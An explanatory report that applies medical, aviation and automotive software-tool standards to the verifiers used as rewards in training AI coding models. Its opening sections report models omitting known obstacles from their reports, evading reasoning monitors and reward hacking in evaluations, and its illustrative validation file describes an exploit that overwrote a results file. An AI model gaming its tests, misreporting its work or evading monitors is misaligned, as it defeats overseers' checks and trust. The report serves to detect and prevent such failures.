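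The trend has not reversed since, though it has become harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November card as reporting results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new models more often left known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. Such changes make the tests more informative but weaken comparisons with older models.

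Outside benchmarks can give every developer's model the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in late 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with 50.9% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. With only 25 scenarios, the exact rates depend a good deal on which shortcuts Gray Swan chose to offer, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 60%. The low rates also suggest that current training methods can make blatant test gaming rare, even if they do not eliminate it.

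Evaluators who work before a release have less freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received confidential information. The published post was still unflattering, but outsiders cannot tell what a developer measured and did not publish.

These reports compare models but do not describe the verifiers used in training, which is the most important gap for anyone choosing a verifier. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of outputs during reinforcement learning, but does not separate their effects. A developer could do so by training two copies of a large model on the same tasks, one with an isolated checker and one without, then auditing both for exploits and honest errors.

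## What IEC 62304 requires of tests

AI developers decide for themselves how carefully to check the tests they use as a reward. Medical device manufacturers have a standard for this kind of work, IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current version, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines the 2006 first edition with a 2015 amendment. It covers software built into a device, such as the controller of an infusion pump, and software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that analyses scans.

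The standard mostly lists work that the manufacturer must do and document, in five processes: development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes) and problem resolution. The manufacturer chooses the order of the work and the format of the documents. An auditor checks compliance by inspecting the documents and assessing the processes. According to an annex, IEC set requirements for processes because it believes that testing alone cannot show that software is safe in operation. The proofs about finite test suites support that belief.

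### Verification, validation and safety classes

IEC 62304 defines verification as "confirmation through provision of objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". It does not define validation, which in this field usually means confirming that the finished device meets its users' needs and intended use.

Suppose a bedside monitor collects a list of readings every minute and sounds an alarm if the largest is above a limit. Verification can establish that the software finds the largest reading and sounds the alarm when that reading is above the limit. Validation could reveal that the limit is too high to warn a nurse in time. IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. IEC refers manufacturers to other standards for these, such as IEC 82304-1.

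Verification in this sense, like a sound verifier, checks only against a specification, which may be wrong. The standard gives some protection against this. Clause 5.2.6 requires the manufacturer to check that the software requirements are testable and unambiguous and do not contradict one another. For software that could injure someone, clause 7.1.2 lists an incorrect or incomplete specification among the possible causes of harm to consider.

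The amount of work depends on the software's safety class. The class reflects the worst harm to which the software could contribute, after allowing for protective measures outside the software:

- *Class A*: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable.
- *Class B*: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is an injury that is not serious.
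- *Class C*: the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

If a missed alarm could lead to a patient's death, the monitor's software is in Class C. A separate hardware alarm might reduce the risk enough to move the software to Class A. Better tests cannot lower the class because, under an annex to the standard, manufacturers estimate the risk by assuming that the software will fail. Class C requirements also apply to software the manufacturer has not yet classified.

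### The clauses that concern tests

The table lists the main requirements for tests and related tools. Where a clause includes the words "as appropriate", the manufacturer can omit the work if it documents a justification.

| Clause | What the manufacturer has to do | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.6 | Plan what to verify, by which tasks, at which milestones and against which acceptance criteria | A, B, C |
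| 5.1.10 | Control the tools and settings that could affect the software | B, C |
| 5.5.2 | Establish ways to verify units and, if these are tests, evaluate the test procedures for adequacy | B, C |
| 5.5.3 | Set acceptance criteria for units before integration, and ensure that units meet them | B, C |
| 5.5.4 | Add criteria for matters such as fault handling, initialisation and boundary conditions | C |
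| 5.5.5 | Verify the units and document the results | B, C |
| 5.6.5 | Evaluate the integration test procedures for adequacy | B, C |
| 5.7.1 | Test the whole software system against all its requirements, and evaluate the adequacy of the strategies and procedures | A, B, C |
| 9 | Report, investigate and resolve problems | A, B, C |

A *unit* is a part of the software that the manufacturer does not divide further, so the manufacturer decides how large it is. Unit verification is optional for Class A. The other classes require it, but a manufacturer could review the code instead of testing it. IEC's three examples of acceptance criteria for a unit are that the code implements its requirements, fits the design of its interfaces, and follows the coding standards.

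The additional criteria for Class C would help in testing the largest-number function. A program that starts its running maximum at zero has an initialisation fault, which matters if the monitor's readings can be negative. An empty list is a boundary condition. Clause 5.5.4 lists both initialisation and boundary conditions, so a manufacturer would have to deal with them or explain in writing why they are irrelevant. But the clause doesn't specify any inputs, and the fault of returning the last element does not obviously fall under any of its eight topics.

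Integration testing comes next, when the manufacturer combines units into larger parts. The tests must check whether the combined software performs as intended, and the manufacturer must repeat enough earlier tests to show that integration has not introduced new defects. The manufacturer must also keep enough records for someone to repeat the tests.

Clause 5.7.1 comes closest to describing a test oracle. It requires system tests "expressed as input stimuli, expected outcomes, pass/fail criteria and procedures" that together cover all the software requirements. As with code coverage, tests can cover every requirement and still accept a wrong program. If the only requirement is to return the largest number, the original three-test suite covers it completely but accepts the program that returns the last element. An auditor could object only under the second half of the clause, which requires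 the manufacturer to evaluate whether the procedures are adequate.

Clause 5.7.4 provides a better remedy for tests that require too much by requiring a record of which tests belong to which requirements. A test for the message "list is empty" would be easy to spot in that record because no requirement mentions the message. The 2006 edition addressed the problem more directly by also requiring the manufacturer to verify that system test procedures trace to software requirements. The amendment deleted that item but still requires the record.

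An annex also raises the oracle problem. It distinguishes *white-box* tests, designed using knowledge of the code, from *black-box* tests, based on the specification. A white-box test is accurate only if the tester knows what the software is supposed to do, and it can miss a feature that the programmer forgot. A black-box test can reveal the missing feature but may leave some of the code untested. The annex concludes that a manufacturer might need both.

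### From "correctness" to "adequacy"

Clause 5.6.5 is a single sentence, which in the 2006 edition required the manufacturer to evaluate the integration test procedures for "correctness". The 2015 amendment changed "correctness" to "adequacy", both here and in clause 5.5.2, on unit tests. It also changed "verify" in the heading of clause 5.6.5 to "evaluate", the verb the sentence already used.

The introduction to IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) gives older software and safety classification as the reasons for the amendment but does not explain the new wording. Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, interprets that wording to mean that the manufacturer must judge whether a test procedure is suitable, not whether someone applied it correctly.

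The new word also fits what is known about false acceptances. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the three-test suite as correct under the old wording, but the suite is not adequate. Tests with wrong expected values still do not meet the new wording, since a test that expects 0 for [0,4] is unsuitable for its purpose.

IEC 62304 leaves manufacturers to decide what makes a test procedure adequate. It defines evaluation as a systematic determination of how far something meets "its specified criteria", but gives no criteria for test procedures. Johner Institute derives some from an annex: a suitable order for integrating the parts, the right test objectives, a suitable method for choosing test cases, and suitable tools. It adds that manufacturers usually do this evaluation by reviewing the integration plan.

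A review of the plan can reveal missing cases, such as empty lists, but it is a weak way to find false acceptances because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass. Neither clause prevents a manufacturer from using mutation analysis as evidence of adequacy, and for Class C software it would be a sensible addition to the review.

### Tools, changes and problems

A test result also depends on the software that runs the test. SWE-bench, for example, accepted wrong patches because it parsed its test logs incorrectly. Clause 5.1.10 requires manufacturers of Class B and C software to control development tools and settings that could affect the device's software. IEC's examples are compiler versions, build scripts and environment settings. A program that runs tests arguably falls outside this clause because it does not alter the code under test. Clause 5.7.5 explicitly requires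 the test record to name the relevant test tools, along with the software version, the configuration, the date and the person responsible.

Clause 8.2 allows the manufacturer to change a controlled item only after approving a change request. The manufacturer must then verify the change and repeat any earlier verification that the change invalidated. The same process would suit a verifier used as a reward, because its measured error rates no longer apply once a developer changes it.

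These clauses require manufacturers to control a tool's version and changes, but not to show that the tool works. Other rules cover validating development and quality-system tools.

Clause 9 sets out what happens when someone finds a problem in the device's software. The manufacturer has to:

1. write a problem report that includes how serious the problem is;
2. investigate the cause and assess whether it affects safety;
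3. request a change, or document why none is needed;
4. verify that the change solved the problem and did not introduce another.

The manufacturer must also look for trends across problem reports. Clause 9 mentions only problems in the device's software, but clause 5.1.1 also requires a plan for handling problems in other work products, which should include the tests.

This process can correct a false rejection, because a failed test leads to an investigation, but a false acceptance does not start it.

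Johner Institute complains that when an integration test fails, many manufacturers skip the problem resolution process in clause 9 and modify the software until it meets the specification. Johner considers this contrary to both the text and the idea of the standard. Reinforcement learning does something similar by design, since the policy changes without anyone investigating the rejection. The closest equivalent to clause 9 in training would be to investigate a sample of rejections, and also a sample of acceptances, since nobody complains about those.

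### What the standard leaves out

IEC 62304 does not limit the share of wrong programs that a test suite may accept, and it does not prescribe a mutation score or minimum code coverage. It also does not address the use of tests as training rewards.

IEC explains in an annex that engineers have no agreed method for estimating the probability that software will fail, so the standard sets requirements for the work instead of a numerical target for the result. The annex makes a partial exception for software that has been on the market for some time, because records of its use may support an estimate.

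A manufacturer can still set its own numbers. Clause 5.1.6 requires acceptance criteria for each item that needs verification, and a test suite could be such an item. The plan could require the suite to kill every mutant that is not equivalent to the original and to reject 300 out of 300 independently sampled wrong programs, which is enough for the 1% bound on false acceptances calculated earlier. An auditor could check that the manufacturer had met these criteria, but the standard gives no basis for judging whether 1% is low enough.

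Compliance with IEC 62304 is evidence that a manufacturer planned its tests, reviewed them and kept records. It does not establish the tests' error rate, and two compliant test suites could differ greatly in how many wrong programs they accept.

### Three uses of a verifier

How much of the standard applies to a verifier depends on its connection to the device. The monitor can illustrate three different cases.

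**When the verifier tests the monitor's software**, it is doing what IEC wrote the standard for, so the clauses on unit, integration and system tests apply directly, according to the safety class. IEC defines medical device software by its purpose, as software developed for a medical device or intended for use as one, so a function written by a language model needs the same verification as one written by an employee. If a model also wrote the tests, the manufacturer still has to evaluate whether they are adequate.

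Suppose a developer trains a coding model with unit tests as the reward, and the manufacturer then uses the model to write the monitor's alarm function. The function is medical device software, so the standard applies to it in full. The model is a development tool, not medical device software, because it does not go into the device. For Class C software, clause 5.1.4 requires the software development plan to identify the development tools. For Class B and C, clause 5.1.10 requires the manufacturer to control any tool that could affect the software, and a model that writes the code clearly could. In practice, this probably means recording the model's version and settings and approving any change to them.

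The clauses on adequacy apply only by analogy to the tests that served as the reward, because those tests shaped the tool, not the device. The manufacturer may also have bought the model from a company that does not disclose them. It should still consider the reward tests when it evaluates its own. If the model learned from suites that accept a last-element program, a similar suite at the manufacturer would accept that program too. Tests from a different source, designed with different methods, would provide better evidence.

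Suppose the monitor contains a language model that summarises the readings for a nurse, and the manufacturer trained it with a checker that compares the numbers in each summary with the data. The software containing the model is medical device software. IEC's definition of a software item includes "control data", which plausibly covers the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The finished model therefore needs requirements, acceptance criteria and system tests, like the rest of the software.

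The checker now directly affects what goes into the device. For Class B and C software, the manufacturer can reasonably treat the checker, along with its tolerances, answer keys and random seeds, as a tool under clause 5.1.10. The clause would then require the manufacturer to control versions and changes, but not to measure how often the checker rewards a wrong summary. A limit on that rate, or a requirement to audit rewarded outputs during training, would go beyond the text.

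The manufacturer might also want to use the same checker for the system tests. No clause forbids this, but a pass would be weak evidence, because training has already selected for summaries that pass. A summary could give every number correctly and still describe a dangerous trend as harmless. Clause 5.7.1 requires an evaluation of adequacy, which gives a reviewer grounds to demand separate tests.

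Other parts of the standard fit a trained model poorly. Clause 5.4.2 requires a design for each Class C unit that is detailed enough to implement correctly, but nobody writes a model's weights from a design. Clause 8.2 requires approval before each change, so a model that kept learning in use would conflict with it unless the manufacturer could approve a defined range of changes in advance.

Clause 5.3.5 is a useful analogy for training in the last two cases. It requires manufacturers of Class C software to identify where parts must be kept separate to control a risk, and to state how they will ensure the separation works. IEC's example is to run the parts on different processors with no shared resources. The clause concerns parts of the device's software, but the same reasoning applies to keeping a policy's program separate from the tests that score it.

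### The second edition

Standards bodies' records and reports from people who follow the committee suggest that the second edition of IEC 62304 will be published much later than August 2026, the date several vendors' websites announced.

IEC has already tried once to produce a new edition of the standard, without success. IEC's *Health software* (2019), a draft for comment and approval, would have extended the standard from medical devices to health software in general, including products that people use at home. A further draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), went to a vote between January and March 2021. Johner Institute reports that the project's status changed to "withdrawn" around the end of 2021.

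The current project to revise IEC 62304 is at an early stage. Serbia's national standards body (ISS) records in *IEC 62304 ED2* that a working draft was approved in April 2025 for registration as a committee draft, a version on which national committees comment. It gives 29 May 2026 as the date for the committee draft. In July 2026, Johner Institute reported that the 2025 draft had received just under 1,500 comments and that the working group planned to issue a second committee draft within weeks. Johner did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. IEC's forecast was October 2028.

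The 2015 text therefore remains the one to use. Singapore adopted it unchanged as a national standard in 2025 (Singapore Standards, *SS IEC 62304:2025*, 2025). Some of the confusion may come from IEC's page for the first edition, *Medical device software* (2006), which lists a "stability date" of 2026. The committee has decided not to change the text until that date, after which it can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the standard.

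The new edition may change how the requirements depend on risk. According to Johner Institute, the new edition's design specification calls for methods whose rigour is "commensurate" with the product's intended use and risk. For design reviews, these would range from pair programming to formal review. The German committee has discussed letting manufacturers keep something like Classes B and C within a new "Software Process Rigor Level II". The class letters in the current clauses may therefore be changed or dropped.

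## Validating a verifier as a software tool

ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at medical device companies, requires a company to show that its test tools work, which IEC 62304 does not. Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485, quoted in I3CGlobal's *Validation of Software*, requires a company to validate software used in its quality management system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or its application. Validating a tool means showing that it is fit for its intended use. According to RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, this includes software used in design, development and testing, so the requirement covers a program that runs unit tests on an infusion pump's code.

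### Rules for medical devices, aircraft and cars

A company must validate any software that automates testing, even if it bought the software ready-made, according to *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The guidance cites a rule that disappeared on 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, but most of its advice still stands. The aim of validation is a level of confidence that suits the hazard, because "a developer cannot test forever". The FDA traced 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of them the defect was introduced by a change made after the original release, which is a good reason to validate a tool again after each change.

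The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is nonbinding and replaced the section on production and quality-system software in the older guidance. A company first states what each function of the software is for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. One example is a system that restocks materials automatically. The risk is high if the system also checks the materials, because nobody would catch its mistake, but not if a qualified person checks them before use.

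Aviation has a separate standard for this, DO-330, which dates from 2011. It sets out how to *qualify* a tool, which means showing that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* gives the three criteria that determine how much evidence a tool needs:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
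2. The tool could miss an error, and the company uses its results to justify skipping other checks or development steps.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the check it performs.

TQL-1 is the strictest of the five qualification levels. For the most critical software, a tool needs TQL-1 if it meets the first criterion, TQL-4 if it meets the second, and TQL-5 if it meets the third. LDRA puts its own test tools at TQL-5. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-330 in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and a vendor's *DO-330 Tool Qual Package* (2026) suggests that companies still use it.

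For cars, the rules are in part 8 of ISO 26262, whose current edition is the second, from 2018. A third is being prepared, and Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecasts its publication in 2028.

The vocabulary differs, but the reasoning is much the same in all three industries:

1. State exactly what the tool is for.
2. Ask whether it could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one.
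3. Ask whether a later step would catch the tool's mistake.
4. Collect more evidence where the harm would be greater and a later catch less likely.

### Rating a test runner

Suppose a carmaker uses a program to run unit tests on its braking software. ISO 26262 first requires a *tool impact* rating for that program. As Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch summarize it in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, the rating is TI2 if a tool failure could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave one undetected, and TI1 otherwise. The test runner does not change the braking software, but it could report a pass for code that failed, so it is rated TI2.

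The second rating, *tool error detection*, runs from TD1, for high confidence that the process will prevent or detect the tool's failure, to TD3, for low or unknown confidence. To list possible failures, Wildmoser and colleagues suggest going through the tool's outputs with prompts such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". Here is how one might rate four failures of the test runner:

| Failure | What could catch it | Rating |
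|---|---|---|
| Skips some tests and reports success | A script compares the number of results with the number of tests | TD1 |
| Reports every test as passed | Each run includes a test that has to fail | TD1 |
| Tests yesterday's version of the code | An engineer checks version numbers in some of the logs | TD2 |
| Treats 9.0 and 9.4 as equal | Road tests, by luck | TD3 |

The two ratings determine the *tool confidence level*. A TI1 tool is always TCL1, which requires no qualification. For a TI2 tool, the level matches the detection rating, so TD3 gives TCL3. A cautious assessor would base the rating on the worst failure in the table and classify the test runner as TCL3.

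The carmaker could then qualify the runner or improve detection. If a script checked the version number before every run, and each run included a pair of numbers that the runner must treat as different, all four failures might be rated TD1, which would put the runner at TCL1. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools* shows the same approach for a tool that starts at TCL3. The standard gives no numerical threshold for "high" confidence in detection, so the rating depends on the assessor's judgement.

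These ratings concern the program that runs the tests. A flawless runner can still run a weak suite, such as the three tests that accept a program that just returns the last element. When test results are used as a reward, the developer should treat the runner, the tests and the expected values as one tool, because the policy learns from their combined result.

### When the verdict is a reward

In ordinary use, a test runner that accepts a faulty program only misses an existing error. When its verdict is used as a training reward, a false acceptance can also introduce errors into later programs, because it changes the model that writes them.

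The FDA's 2026 guidance gives a debugger as an example of a tool that the validation requirement doesn't cover. A programmer uses it while writing a quality-management system and removes all its content before the system goes into use. Reward tests differ from the debugger because their effect on the model's weights remains after the developer deletes them, even though no test file ends up in a device such as a pump.

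DO-330's rule for tools used to make other tools fits better. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that a tool that could inject an error into a second tool needs the same qualification level as the second tool, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. By analogy, reward tests for a model that writes critical flight software would need TQL-1, like the model itself. Qualifying a code generator already takes about as much work as qualifying the flight software, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a language model. The practical alternative is to check the model's code separately. According to the aviation topic paper *FTP 1055*, a tool that could introduce errors needs no qualification if someone verifies its output independently of the tool.

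Training also weakens evidence from past use. ISO 26262 allows a company to cite past use of a tool, but TÜV SÜD lists conditions: the same purpose and use cases, a comparable environment, enough data and an unchanged specification. Training a policy breaks the condition of a comparable environment, because the programs that the verifier checks keep changing. Version control would not reveal this, because no controlled file has changed.

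There is some direct evidence that a verifier's accuracy can decay in this way. In a run Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak language-model judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. In another run, which used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. Neither verifier was a test suite, and a stronger medical judge showed no such decay. False acceptances also hardly changed in Zhang's results on short Python tasks. Earlier evidence of a verifier's accuracy may therefore still hold later in training, but the developer has to measure again to find out.

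Fixing a faulty verifier does not remove what the policy has already learned from its rewards, so the developer may have to return to a copy of the model saved before the error had much effect. Errors in an ordinary test runner are easier to correct, because a company can rerun the fixed runner on old code and get correct verdicts.

### An illustrative validation file

Suppose a pump manufacturer trains a model to write functions that convert a prescribed dose into a pumping rate. In one task, the correct formula is

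$$\text{rate (mL/h)} = \frac{\text{dose (µg/kg/min)} \times \text{weight (kg)} \times 60}{1000 \times \text{concentration (mg/mL)}}.$$

A dose of 5 for a 70 kg patient, at a concentration of 1.6, gives a rate of 13.125 mL/h. If every test uses a 70 kg patient, a program that always assumes 70 kg will pass. For a 3.5 kg baby, it would set the rate 20 times too high.

The file below is an illustration. No standard prescribes it, and all its results are invented.

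1. *Intended use.* The tests reward one named model during training on 600 dose-calculation tasks. They are not evidence for releasing pump software, which needs its own verification under IEC 62304.
2. *Hazards.* A false acceptance could teach the model to ignore a patient's weight, confuse units or skip the maximum-rate check. A nurse might not notice the resulting overdose. A false rejection could also be dangerous: if a test fails programs that refuse a concentration of zero, the model learns to leave out that safeguard.
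3. *Reference results.* Two engineers independently solved every task from its description, and a third confirmed their solutions. The tests rejected 15 of the 1,200 programs, on 12 tasks that required a rounding rule the description did not mention. The team corrected those tests.
4. *Mutant results.* Of 12,000 mutants, 600 survived. Reviewers judged 480 of them equivalent to the original and 120 faulty, including several that used a fixed weight. New tests now reject all 120 and still accept the 1,200 correct programs.
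5. *Adversarial search.* Two engineers and a coding agent spent three days trying to get wrong programs accepted. They found 14, one of which overwrote the results file. The team moved scoring to a separate machine and repaired the tests. A second search of the same length, by different people, found none.
6. *Policy sample.* After the last repair, the team drew one wrong program for each of 300 tasks from the untrained policy. The tests accepted none, so the false-acceptance rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.
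7. *Held-out tests.* A separate team wrote a second suite from the task descriptions without seeing the first. Nobody uses it as a reward or to choose between saved models. Every 100 steps it runs on a sample of accepted programs, and a person reads each failure, since the second suite may be the one at fault.
8. *Version control.* The record identifies the tests, expected values, tolerances, time limits, libraries and runner. Each reward in the training log carries the version that produced it, so the team can trace which updates a faulty version affected.
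9. *Triggers for revalidation.* The team repeats the affected checks after any change to those items, a change of model or a new type of task. It pauses training if more than 2% of sampled accepted programs are confirmed wrong, if the reward jumps without explanation, or if anyone reports a new exploit. It draws a new policy sample every 500 steps even if nothing seems wrong.
10. *Conclusion.* A named engineer approves the tests for 2,000 steps, with the date. Longer training needs a new approval.

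The first entry limits what anyone can conclude from the rest. If the manufacturer later cited the model's training as a reason to test its code less, the tests would have a new use that this file would not support. The change would be much like a tool moving to DO-330's second criterion.

The 1% bound would still allow up to 500 false acceptances among 50,000 wrong programs. The held-out tests are meant to catch what the sample misses, but they can do this only if they don't miss the same errors as the reward tests. Pothon describes the same concern in DO-330, where a qualified tool that checks an unqualified one should not fail for the same reason.

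The second adversarial search is also necessary. Gupta and Joshi report that after researchers retrained a language-model judge to resist known exploits, a new search still found text that the judge wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Comparison with a research protocol

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of items that researchers should report when they train with a verifier. The list overlaps with the file, but it is meant to help researchers compare published results, whereas the file helps the manufacturer decide whether to use these particular tests.

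| Item | Illustrative file | Gupta and Joshi's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's version and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Errors on the policy's own outputs | Before training and every 500 steps | At the start and end of training |
| Adversarial search | For the tests and their environment | For verifiers that are models |
| Better verifier alongside the reward | Held-out tests | Trusted "oracle" reward |
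| Intended use and possible harm | Yes | No |
| Limits, approval and triggers | Yes | No |
| Repeated runs and several model families | No | Yes |
| Comparison with random rewards | No | Yes |
| Published verdicts and code | No | Yes |

The protocol would improve the file in at least two ways. It would add the share of responses that the verifier could not process. A rise in that share could mean that correct programs are timing out. It would also add a training run with random rewards. If the model improves as much with random rewards as with rewards from the real tests, the manufacturer can't credit the tests with the improvement.

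A researcher can follow the protocol in full and publish an accurate report on a dangerous verifier, because the protocol sets no limit that would stop the training run. That is reasonable for research, but a manufacturer should set its limits before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the results already meet.

### Paperwork and detection

Engineers may object that files like this reward people for completing documents instead of finding errors. A team can fill in all ten entries with weak mutants, a half-hearted search and a held-out suite copied from the first suite. The file then makes a bad verifier look trustworthy, which may be worse than having no file.

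The car industry gives this objection some support. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* describes a common misconception that every tool should be rated TCL1. A team that believes this has an incentive to argue for a high detection rating, since a TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because a company can qualify a tool only for the setting in which the company uses it. A vendor's certificate can't show that the tool works with the buyer's configuration. Bagnara, who works for a company that sells such tools, favours well-made qualification kits, so the criticism doesn't extend to qualification itself.

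The FDA seems to accept part of the criticism. Its 2026 guidance says a record need not contain more evidence than the risk requires, and recommends system logs over screenshots and paper. Its short sample record, for a spreadsheet that tracks defective products, includes a failure in which someone typed text into a numeric field, and the rule the company added to prevent it. Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) describes the change as less documentation and more effort on high-risk functions.

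A validation file is better built from checks that can fail. An auditor can rerun the tests to confirm that they "rejected all 120 faulty mutants", whereas "the team reviewed the tests for adequacy" would be true of almost any suite. An auditor could also secretly weaken some test suites, for instance by changing every patient's weight to 70 kg, and see whether the team's process finds them. If it finds only two out of ten, the manufacturer learns that its process misses most weakened suites, which a document review would not have revealed.

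This partly answers the objection, but an auditor can plant only the faults that somebody thinks of, and a team under pressure may prepare for the audit. The written record is still useful. If an engineer discovers at step 1,800 that a test had the wrong expected value, they can use the record to find the updates it affected and the last model saved before them. Without the record, the manufacturer might have to discard the whole run.
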